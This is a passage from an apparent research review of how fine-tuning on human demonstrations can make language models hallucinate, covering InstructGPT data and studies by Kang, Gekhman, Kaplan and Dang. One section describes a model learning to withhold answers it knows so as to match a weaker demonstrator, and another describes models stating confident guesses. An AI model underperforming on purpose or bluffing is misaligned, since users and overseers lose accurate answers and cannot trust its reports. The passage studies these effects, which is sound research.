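In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind derived the same sum and extended it to what a model does after it has guessed. In their simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens it. Researchers then train a model on records that include the expert's choices and the results, but not what the expert was told.

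The model's predictions are correct when the expert chooses the box. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert opens one, it predicts a prize with certainty, which is right because the expert never misses. When the model chooses the box itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, since every opened box in its training data contained the prize, but the correct probability is now 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own random choice as if it were made by someone who knew where the prize was.

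In a drug answer, the equivalent is a guess in the first sentence that the rest of the answer builds on. After writing "Take 200 mg daily", the model may go on to say how many tablets that is and what to do about a missed dose, all based on 200 mg. In the training data, when an answer had already stated a dose, the pharmacist knew that dose.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert to be imitated chose the best machine 60% of the time. When the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a bad machine in two of three runs of twenty plays each. When it learned only from the payouts, it ended mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but they illustrate how an imitator can keep acting on a guess after results contradict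 it.

The simulation also shows that guessing is reasonable when each guess brings a result. Thompson sampling, a well-known strategy for learning by trial and error, draws a possibility at random, acts on it, and learns from what happens. Someone who asks a chatbot about corvadine will probably not report back, so the model gets no result to learn from.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small if what the model sees reveals most of what the expert knew. For example, a long prompt that quotes the package leaflet leaves the model little to guess. They also argue that recorded demonstrations alone can't fix the problem in general, even with unlimited data. Once the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and an expert would have to be available to show what to do next. This is the theoretical argument for letting a model produce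 its own answers and correcting those.

### When the model knows more than the demonstrator

Gao applies the same reasoning to a model that knows more than the human it copies. The model gathers information it doesn't need, because the human needed it, and then discards some of what it knows so that its decision is no better than the human's. Gao considers this less dangerous than guessing, though it may lead people to underestimate the model.

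A question-answering assistant trained this way can learn to withhold knowledge. Suppose a contractor knows the dose of 30 common drugs out of 100 and writes "I'm not sure, ask a pharmacist" for the other 70. The base model knows 90 of the 100, including the contractor's 30. If it learns to recognize which drugs a layperson knows, it can fit the demonstrations best by declining those 70 questions, even though it could have answered 60 of them. Goldberg expects that when one model copies another, the copy may likewise make up facts that only the original knew and decline questions that only the copy could answer.

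Gao notes that one model can have both faults, in different subjects. The strongest models now often beat specialists on questions with a checkable answer, so imitation is more likely to make them withhold or overwrite what they know than to make them invent doses.

### When the demonstrator is guessing too

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg mainly discuss cases where the person writing the answer knows it. None of them works out what a model learns when neither the writer nor the model knows the answer, and the writer gives one without hedging anyway. The Decoder's report comes closest, with a remark that training on incorrect answers can cause a model to withhold information. The rest of the argument about such writers follows from their reasoning, but they don't make it themselves.

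If an untrained contractor writes the answer instead of the pharmacist, the hidden quantity *h* is whatever number came into the contractor's head, rather than the true dose. A model that doesn't know the dose learns much the same habit from either writer. It can't tell a true number from a false one, so it learns to answer a question about a dose with a number. Experts' answers can therefore teach a model to guess, and answers from people who don't know the subject may be no worse in this respect.

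Guesses do more damage where the model knows the answer. A pharmacist's demonstration then rewards the model for writing the answer it believes, which Schulman and Goldberg both count as the good case, while a wrong guess rewards it for writing something else. Suppose the model assigns 95% probability to 20 mg, the correct dose, while contractors pick 20, 50 and 200 mg equally often. If the model sees enough such demonstrations and can recognize the questions that laypeople guess at, it minimizes its loss by writing each dose a third of the time. It would then give the wrong dose two times in three for drugs whose doses it knows. This is the extreme case, and if contractors pick the right dose more often than any single wrong one, a system that always picks the most likely answer can average out their errors.

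A confident tone also stops indicating that an answer is right. Suppose a contractor is right 60% of the time and always sounds confident. A reader who notices the tone should still put the chance of a right answer at 60%. If another contractor with the same knowledge sounded confident in 90% of their right answers and only 30% of their wrong ones, their confident answers would be right about 82% of the time. Ordinary text probably contains some link between confidence and accuracy, since people tend to hedge when they are unsure, and a base model can learn it. Training on demonstrations by confident guessers would remove that link from the assistant's replies.

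A pharmacist who is always right and never hedges also provides no example of the link. But the contractor had reason to hedge and didn't, on just the kind of question where an example would have been useful.

Honest hedges don't automatically solve this. Suppose a contractor answers 50 questions flatly and hedges on another 50, always according to what they know. The model doesn't know the answers to 30 of the 100. How much it can learn from the hedges depends on where those 30 questions fall:

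| Relation between the contractor's gaps and the model's | Unknown to the model among 50 hedged answers | Unknown to the model among 50 flat answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same facts are hard for both | 30 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 15 | 15 |
| What the contractor knows, the model tends not to | 5 | 25 |

In the top row, the model can learn to hedge when it is unsure, because its uncertainty predicts the contractor's hedges. In the middle row, its uncertainty doesn't predict them, and the easiest thing to learn is to hedge on half of all questions or on certain subjects. In the bottom row, it would learn to hedge on what it knows. That could happen if contractors wrote confidently about their own towns and workplaces, which a model may know little about, and hedged on pharmacology, which a model can learn from handbooks. Kang and colleagues' experiment with planted "I don't know" answers fits the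 top two rows.

Schulman similarly argues that demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so, because the right moment depends on what the model knows. Goldberg adds that a developer can use demonstrations to stop a model from answering certain kinds of questions, such as those about people, but that this is a weak substitute for having it decline when it doesn't know the answer.

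### Whether the model simply learns the fact

Some readers of Goldberg's note objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, or enough of them to change what it knows. If so, a demonstration about *Solo* adds the title to the graph and teaches the model a true fact rather than a bad habit. One reader compared this to the original training on internet text, and said everyone agrees that such training doesn't teach a model to lie.

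The objection is right about the demonstrated question. Each pass over the data makes *Solo* more likely as the answer, and Goldberg had already accepted that memorizing it is harmless. But the argument is about questions without a demonstration. One update to the weights can raise the probability of *Solo* after the demonstrated question and also the probability of a definite title after any question about a film. The titles differ between demonstrations, but each demonstration gives a definite one, so training reinforces the habit of naming a title far more than it reinforces any single fact.

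The small amount of fine-tuning data supports the same conclusion. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote that its procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training, and so had a limited ability to teach new capabilities. It described fine-tuning as a way to unlock what GPT-3 could already do. If about 1,600 of InstructGPT's demonstrations were open questions, a model that memorized them all would still lack nearly all the facts it had lacked before.

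None of this proves that the habit spreads. A model might learn *Solo* and change nothing else, or it might learn to give definite answers only about films. The mathematics shows only what a perfect imitator would do on questions like those in the training data, although Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds". Experiments are needed to show whether a real model, trained briefly on a few thousand answers, comes to behave that way. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues shows that the comparison with the original training counts against the objection.

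### InstructGPT's hallucination rates

Another reader objected that OpenAI's figures contradict the argument. If imitation teaches a model to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects it, the SFT model, which was trained only on demonstrations, should hallucinate the most. But OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives a hallucination rate of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT.

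But OpenAI measured these rates only on tasks with a supplied text. The contractor and the model could both read it, so there was no hidden fact to guess, and the argument doesn't predict any harm. Goldberg expects demonstrations to work well on this kind of task. The result is good evidence that demonstrations can reduce invention, but not that they do so when the model has to answer from memory.

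TruthfulQA comes closer. It has 817 short questions without a source text, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues report how many answers were true, and how many were both true and informative, for the largest version of each model. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of answers that were true only because they committed to nothing:

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
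|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, source text supplied | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA: false | 71.6% | 48.5% | 28.8% |
| TruthfulQA: true but uninformative | 3.3% | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |

Training on demonstrations barely changed the share of useful true answers, but it raised the share of questions on which the model avoided committing itself from about 3% to 24%. This is some evidence against the claim that imitation teaches a model to answer no matter what, since the model apparently learned the opposite from these demonstrations. It doesn't refute the argument, which assumes that demonstrations are worded without hedging, because the contractors may have written enough cautious answers to make that assumption false. But it does show that the effect of demonstrations depends on their content.

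The SFT model could also decline questions selectively. When it was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, its false answers fell from 48.5% to 14.8%, while its true and informative answers fell only from 27.1% to 20.6%. So it could partly separate its good answers from its bad ones, but did not fully use this ability by default. That fits Schulman's view that models can often estimate whether they can answer a simple question correctly, but lack training in when to express that estimate.

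Both sides of the comparison have weaknesses. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, which a model may repeat because they were common in its training text, not because it lacks a fact. Other models, rather than people, judged the answers behind these percentages. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from a different model than the SFT model in the table. OpenAI trained the table's model on the demonstrations 16 times over, but trained InstructGPT's starting point on them only twice, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, so the last two columns differ in more than reinforcement learning. The hallucination rates from Ouyang and colleagues pool three sizes of model, and a reply to the objection pointed out that, in the breakdown by size, the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only among the largest models.

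Reinforcement learning did not reliably teach InstructGPT when to hedge, either. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so the raters rewarded hedged wording and the model learned to produce it even where the answer was plain.

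### Errors that need no demonstrations

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation of hallucination in which contractors play almost no part. Its first half is a theorem about base models. Suppose you want to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors, and use a language model to do it, by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Test this on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half random errors. The theorem connects the share that the model sorts wrongly, err_sort, with the share of errors in the text it generates, err:

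$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

|V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. For a birthday, where there are 364 wrong dates against one right date and "I don't know", the ratio is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, and ordinary training keeps it small, because a model for which it is large could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-trained base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones, even if every birthday in its training text was correct.

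For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that if 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The argument is much the same as Gao's. The people who write obituaries know the birthday and state it, but a model that imitates obituaries without knowing the birthday has to spread its probability over the possible dates. Ordinary training on text therefore teaches a model to guess for the same reason that demonstrations might, and it uses vastly more text.

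In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, writers answer each question with some probability and otherwise write "I don't know". Only answered questions count toward the facts that appear once in the training data, so the more often writers decline rare questions, the lower the minimum error rate. The theorem also covers training on prompts with responses, including another model's dialogues. Demonstrations can therefore still change how often a model declines.

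The theorem is less useful for understanding wrong demonstrations. Its proof assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues mention false text only informally, as "garbage in, garbage out", which they expect to raise error rates. The earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the theorem builds, can't describe the problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that framework is whatever the source of the training documents can produce, which would include a contractor's "200 mg". A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

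The second half of the explanation concerns later training, since a base model's errors aren't inevitable in a finished assistant. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a lookup table and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, though its output would no longer fit the distribution of ordinary text. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, has said in a talk that later training could in principle eliminate hallucination. According to Kalai and colleagues, hallucination persists because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of getting a dose right, it scores 0.4 points on average by answering and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

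Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses one point, the guess with a 40% chance of being right gains 0.4 points and loses 0.6 on average, so declining is better. Answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. Goldberg had proposed a similar reward in 2023, with a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for declining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers. Goldberg also noted that if a model never writes "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no such answers to reward. The model first needs some demonstrations of declining, even in the wrong places, and reinforcement learning can then teach it when to decline.

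The account of grading is plausible but less well supported than the theorem. The calculation shows that such tests reward guessing, but not how much of any real model's guessing comes from them. Companies don't have to train on the scores they publish, and raters may penalize "I don't know" for reasons unrelated to the tests. Schulman worried that human approval rewards whatever sounds convincing, and that raters often lack the information to check a statement. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, but this helps only when raters notice what they don't know.

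These explanations give demonstrations a smaller role than Schulman and Goldberg did. A base model already guesses before it is trained on demonstrations, and grading gives developers a reason to keep it guessing afterwards. Demonstrations mainly influence how often the model declines to answer and how sure it sounds, and later training can undo that influence. InstructGPT avoided committing to an answer on about 2% of the TruthfulQA questions, as rarely as GPT-3, even though the SFT model did so on 24%. The argument from imitation should matter most for models trained with little or no reinforcement learning, such as a small model trained only on a larger one's answers.

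## Experiments that train models on facts they do not know

Most experiments on this argument use models of that kind. Researchers fine-tune a fairly small base model on thousands of questions with short answers, and usually test it without reinforcement learning. The training answers are mostly true, and the researchers vary whether the base model already knew them.

### How researchers decide what a model knows

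Gekhman and colleagues sort facts into four categories by how reliably the base model answers correctly across ten different prompts. They call the method SLiCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

| Category | Is the right answer the model's most likely one? | Does it turn up in random samples? | Share in one data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | With every prompt | Not needed | 46.6% |
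| MaybeKnown | With some prompts | Not needed | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never | Sometimes | 5.3% |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 15.8% |

The shares come from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, in which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues asked the small base model Qwen 2.5 1.5B for facts such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. They used 20 prompts per question and chose question types on which the model did well, so the shares aren't typical.

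Which category a fact falls into depends partly on chance. If a model has a 1% chance of naming the right dose of corvadine in each of 160 samples, it has a 20% chance of never naming it, and the method would then classify the fact as unknown. A model that knew nothing about a town and guessed its country at random from a list of 100 would have an 80% chance of being right at least once in 160 samples, and the fact would then count as weakly known.

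Kang and colleagues used a looser standard. They called a trivia question unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 samples, and a multiple-choice question unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. Many of their unfamiliar questions would therefore count as MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown under SLiCK.

### New facts make a model worse at old ones

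Gekhman and colleagues ran the first careful test of how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects a model. They trained a Google base model on sets of questions that differed only in the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, so they did little harm early in training. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on facts it had known before, and its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples it had learned.

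A developer can avoid much of this damage by stopping training early. If the same pattern holds for OpenAI's models, the model InstructGPT started from, which was trained for two passes over the demonstrations, was probably damaged less than the SFT model, which was trained for 16.

The errors also spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set. A model that learned unknown facts about where places are could get worse at answering questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. In another test, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered then no longer fell with longer training.

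Becker and colleagues, who varied the share of known claims in crowd-written answers, also reviewed earlier work. They write that after the effect was first reported, other teams found it in longer texts and at the level of single claims. The finding is solid, but researchers disagree about its cause.

### What a model says when it has nothing to go on

A model that can't answer a question will still produce some reply. Kang and colleagues proposed that this reply comes from the training answers to other questions the model couldn't answer. On a familiar training question, a model can lower its loss by using what it knows. On an unfamiliar one it has little to use, but it can still learn what the answers to such questions usually are. The best it can do is to apply one distribution of answers to all of them, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess":

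$$P_{\text{blind}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the written answer to an unfamiliar training question, and *L* is the loss. With the usual SFT loss, the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among these answers. If 60 of 100 answers about unfamiliar drugs are "10 mg", the blind guess gives "10 mg" a probability of 60%, whichever drug the user asks about.

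In the clearest test, the base model Llama 2 7B was trained separately on two sets of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. In the first set, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both resulting models did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved toward half B and half C, even when the right answer was A or D.

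The experiment with planted "I don't know" answers fits the same hypothesis, and so does a version in which every trivia question kept its true answer. The model trained on that version gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar.

Longer answers showed the same pattern less exactly. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries by imitating the first sentences of Wikipedia articles. Of the claims it produced, 47% were true in biographies and 45% in plot summaries. It gave about as much detail on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but more of that detail was false. Asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, it described a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy. The Wikipedia sentences it had imitated always contained such details.

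Of the results in this section, this one bears most directly on incompetent demonstrations, because the blind guess depends on what the demonstrators wrote, whether or not it was true. If contractors who don't know a drug state a dose without hedging, the model should learn to do the same for drugs it doesn't know, using the contractors' favorite numbers. A pharmacist's unhedged answers would teach the same manner but better numbers. Suppose the true doses of obscure drugs are 10 mg in 50% of cases, 20 mg in 30% and 100 mg in 20%. A model that guesses at random with these frequencies is right 38% of the time. If contractors write 10 mg in 20% of their answers, 20 mg in 30% and 100 mg in 50%, a model that guesses with their frequencies sounds just as sure but is right 29% of the time.

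That prediction goes beyond what Kang and colleagues tested. They did not use answers written by people who were guessing, and they kept the right answers to the familiar training questions, whereas a contractor who doesn't know medicine will also write wrong doses for drugs whose doses the model has already learned. They also did not train a model only on familiar questions. Such a model might still guess on unfamiliar ones, since every demonstration in its training contained an answer and models already guess before fine-tuning. So the results show that demonstrations on unfamiliar questions can determine what kind of guess a model makes, but not that they cause it to guess.

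The same pattern appears outside imitation training. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also scored −3, but declined to answer when it scored 0. Reward models, which score answers in place of human raters, had the same weakness. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct generally rated unfamiliar statements as correct.

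This matters when a reward model learns from answers by a model that knows more than it does. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and another on answers sampled from Llama 2 7B itself. Llama's answers on subjects it didn't know were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model raised the share of true facts to 53% for biographies and 54% for plots. With the second, the share reached 64% for biographies and 80% for plots. Human raters who approve every plausible statement they can't check might weaken a reward model in the same way as the GPT-3.5 answers did.

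### Forgetting, and two ways to limit it

Kaplan and colleagues treat the errors that Gekhman's team found as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, and held out another set of HighlyKnown facts. They call a wrong answer about a held-out fact a hallucination, since the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

Within one or two passes over the training data, the model learned the question format and answered up to 93% of the held-out questions correctly. Then it began to learn the new facts, and its held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, leveling off once it had learned nearly all the new facts. A model trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the fall. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained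 only on known facts.

The effect depended on how well the model already knew a fact. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. The model initially got about 15% of WeaklyKnown facts right. It still got most of these right after training on the mixture, but its accuracy fell to 4 or 5% after training only on facts it knew well. Training on well-known facts seems to have made weakly known ones harder to recall. A developer who removes every unfamiliar answer from the demonstrations may therefore make the model lose some of its weaker knowledge.

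One way to prevent the forgetting is to keep the model from learning the new facts at all. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind while freezing everything else:

| What they trained | Known training facts | New training facts | Held-out known facts |
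|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Whole model, known facts only | 99.9% | none | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned how to answer but learned almost none of the new facts, and it forgot very little. Training smaller parts of the feed-forward layers gave intermediate results. In one of these runs, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the held-out ones. Forgetting seems to depend more on how much new material the model learns than on which layers are trained. In the two larger models, training all of the attention layers was not restrictive enough, and Kaplan and colleagues had to limit training to a single component of those layers.

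This result is attractive for a developer with unreliable demonstrators, because a model that can't learn new facts from demonstrations should not learn false ones either. However, the study did not test false facts. The model can also still learn a confident manner, because that is part of the format it learns from the demonstrations.

The second method, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first train on known facts for one pass, so that the model picks up the format, and save a copy, which they call the teacher. They then continue on all the data with an extra term in the loss:

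$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

The added term grows as the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a training answer says that a town the model doesn't know is in Greece, and the teacher would have given Italy 40%, Spain 20% and Greece 5%. The SFT loss rewards only a higher probability for Greece. The added term penalizes lowering the probabilities of Italy and Spain more than is needed to raise that of Greece.

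Held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, against 94.6% without the extra term. Penalties on changes to the model's weights worked much less well, with final held-out accuracy between 78% and 84%. In a later test, preserving the teacher's probabilities for its 76 most likely words at each position was enough to protect accuracy. Preserving them for 76 random words gave no protection, so the benefit came from keeping the probabilities of plausible alternatives.

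The effect was smaller when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 real examples from Alpaca, a public set of model-written demonstrations. After ordinary SFT, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the best that any of their runs reached, but only 2.6 points below the base model, or about six of the test's 229 questions. Self-distillation ended 3.1 points above the base model. Attention-only training ended 4.3 points above it but somewhat reduced the quality of the answers. The methods ranked in the same order as in the main experiment, but these results are weak evidence that ordinary SFT on such data destroys much knowledge.

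### Made-up places

Kaplan and colleagues then considered three explanations for why the model forgets. Behavior cloning could have taught it to answer regardless of what it knows. It might have run out of capacity, so that new facts replaced old ones. Or the new facts might interfere with stored facts that resemble them.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two explanations for the damage by teaching the model facts about places that don't exist. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place to a real country at random. They reasoned that if the model had learned a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of place should do similar damage, because the model knew nothing about either. If it had run out of capacity to store facts, the damage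 should depend on the number of facts and not on the names.

The model learned every invented fact in both cases, but the results were very different. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers it fell by 0 to 4 points, whatever the number of facts. Two further sets replaced one or two pieces of each name with pieces of random identifiers, which allowed a graded comparison at 10,000 facts:

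| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Fall on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity is the average cosine between the model's internal vectors for invented and real places, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

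The proposed mechanism is simple. Treat the model's memory as a table that pairs a vector *k* for each place with a vector *u* for each country. One training step on a new place with country *a* also changes the score of country *y* for an old place, by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar{u}\rangle\;\langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The first factor, η, is the size of the step. The second measures how far the step favors country *y*, where ū is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. The third is the similarity of the two places. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are close. Training on a random identifier instead of Bergadena gives an equally strong push, but it affects Milan less because the identifier's vector is farther from Milan's.

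The model's internal vectors for real places also moved 11% during training on name-like places, compared with 5% during training on random identifiers and about 5% under self-distillation. This is separate evidence for interference because it concerns the model's internal state and not just its answers.

However, the mathematics doesn't fit all the numbers. In the full version, the risk of forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their average squared similarity to the old one. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 should therefore interfere about 40 times as much as 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71. In the experiment, the identifiers did less damage, at most 4 points compared with 10.3 for the places. The measured similarity may include a harmless component that all inputs share. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only which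 conditions will be worse, and it does this well when the number of facts is fixed.

### Whether interference replaces behavior cloning

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference is a main cause of these hallucinations and that a purely behavioral explanation doesn't fit. But *PRISM* (2026), which proposes another change to the SFT loss, still uses the imitation account, describing imitation as pushing models to confidently reproduce answers beyond what they reliably know.

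Much of the conflict disappears when the two kinds of error are separated. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions the model used to answer correctly, while Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions it could never answer. If fine-tuning on random identifiers had taught the model to name a country for any place, it would still say that Milan is in Italy, because it had already learned that, and its score on the held-out questions would not change. The new habit would show only if the model was asked about a real village that the base model couldn't place and had the option to say it didn't know.

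The random identifiers have another weakness as a test of behavior cloning. They look nothing like real place names, so a model could learn to guess for identifiers and rely on memory for names. A learned habit may well spread more readily to questions that resemble the training questions, so it could also explain the graded results. But it doesn't obviously explain why the internal vectors for real places moved.

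The evidence for interference is good in cases where a model loses facts it had. Interference explains why Gekhman and colleagues' model got worse at questions about known facts, which weakens their interpretation that the model learned a habit of giving unsupported answers. Kang and colleagues instead measured how a model answers questions about things it doesn't know. Their results support one part of the behavior-cloning argument, that a model's reply to an unfamiliar question follows its demonstrations. A direct comparison would train one model on known facts alone and another on both known and unknown facts, then ask both about real places that neither can locate and count how often each declines to answer.

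A contractor who includes an obscure but true detail in a demonstration could cause both errors at once. The detail could make the model forget something similar, and the unhedged wording could teach it to state such details when it doesn't know them.

### Types of fact and the wording of questions

Neither account fully explains how the damage spreads from one kind of question to another. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied this with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. The researchers taught a base model the facts about 2,000 of these people by training it further on biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half. The unknown facts were those about the remaining 1,000 people.

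When all the training questions about one attribute, such as birth year, were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute for known people fell from 54% to 25%, averaged over the four attributes. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only about 1.5 points. On a separate test of real facts from Wikidata, accuracy fell from about 20% to 16%.

The damage depended on the mix of known and unknown facts within each type of fact, as well as on the total number of unknown facts. When Dang and colleagues replaced a small part of the birth-year questions with unknown ones, the damage was slight if they kept the remaining known questions but severe if they removed them. Part of the difference may be that, without the known questions, the model got no practice recalling birth years it knew. Either way, a few demonstrations on a subject where everything is new to the model could do more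 harm than the same demonstrations in a set that also covers familiar parts of the subject.

Dang and colleagues also trained models on reasoning tasks built from the same facts, such as whether a person was born in an odd-numbered year. After training on people the model did not know, its performance on the original task fell by 26%. Performance also fell on variants of the task, mainly those with similar wording. The drop was 19% when the wording was similar and the meaning was the same, and 17% when the wording was similar but the meaning was different, such as asking whether the year was even. It was only about 7% when the wording changed but the meaning stayed the same.

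This may be because the model uses the name in the question less. Dang and colleagues measured how strongly the attention layers drew on the person's name as the model produced the answer. This fell as the share of unknown facts grew, in step with accuracy. A model that hardly uses the name has to answer from the rest of the question, so it gives a typical birth year instead of that person's. This resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess, except that here it affects people the model knows about. *PRISM* cites earlier work that similarly found that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts led models to give generic, plausible answers even when they had stored the specific one.

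Attention is probably only part of the cause. A penalty that held the attention outputs steady reduced the damage on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata test. But on the Wikidata test and the unaffected attributes, attention to the key names fell further than without the penalty, so attention can fall further even when there is less damage.

The damage was also largely reversible. In another experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model mostly on unknown facts, then on a smaller number of known ones. When 20% of the facts were known, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and far higher than when the same examples came in random order. Even 5% helped considerably, and so did known facts about other attributes. The model can't have lost all the facts it had stopped producing, since a little training on different facts brought them back. This suggests that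 developers could end training with demonstrations that the model's existing knowledge supports.

### True answers, invented answers and wrong ones

When these studies drew unknown facts from real data, the facts were true. Gekhman and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia or the related database Wikidata, as did Kaplan and colleagues in their main experiment. Kang and colleagues used the correct answers to trivia questions. Dang and colleagues also repeated their main test with real facts and reported a 37% drop on the affected type of question. In the corvadine example, these experiments correspond to the pharmacist who writes "20 mg" when the model doesn't know the dose. They show that correct answers from competent people can do harm, but they don't compare that harm with the effect of wrong answers.

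The invented facts are closer to answers from writers who did not know the subject. A program that picks a country at random for Bergadena is like a contractor who has never heard of the place and names a country anyway. The model has nothing to check either answer against, so it should learn both in much the same way. Kaplan and colleagues also varied the answers, using real countries, made-up countries and meaningless codes. With a million name-like places, the fall was 38, 38 and 41 points respectively. So for subjects new to the model, the type of answer hardly affected the damage to the model's knowledge of other facts. I expect wrong answers about such subjects to do about as much of this damage as right ones.

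None of these four studies trained a model on answers that contradict a fact it had already learned, as when a contractor writes "200 mg" and the model has learned "20 mg". Nor did any of them use mistakes that many laypeople share, which would push the model in the same direction repeatedly, whereas random countries largely cancel out. The models were also small. Most had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest, in a supplementary test by Dang and colleagues, had 32 billion. A current frontier model has learned far more facts, so fewer true answers will be new to it, and a larger share of a contractor's mistakes will contradict something it has learned.

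## Measurements of confident tone and calibration after training

The experiments on unknown facts mostly counted right and wrong answers. Those counts would not reveal whether a model had learned to sound like a contractor without learning any of the contractor's facts. To check for this, researchers have measured models' tone separately from their accuracy and compared models' confidence before and after training.

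### Small models that copied ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers, and many concluded that the copies were nearly as good as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion by fine-tuning base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers they had gathered from the internet. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good or better.

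The copies did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, the base model | 17 | 20 |
| Trained on the ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
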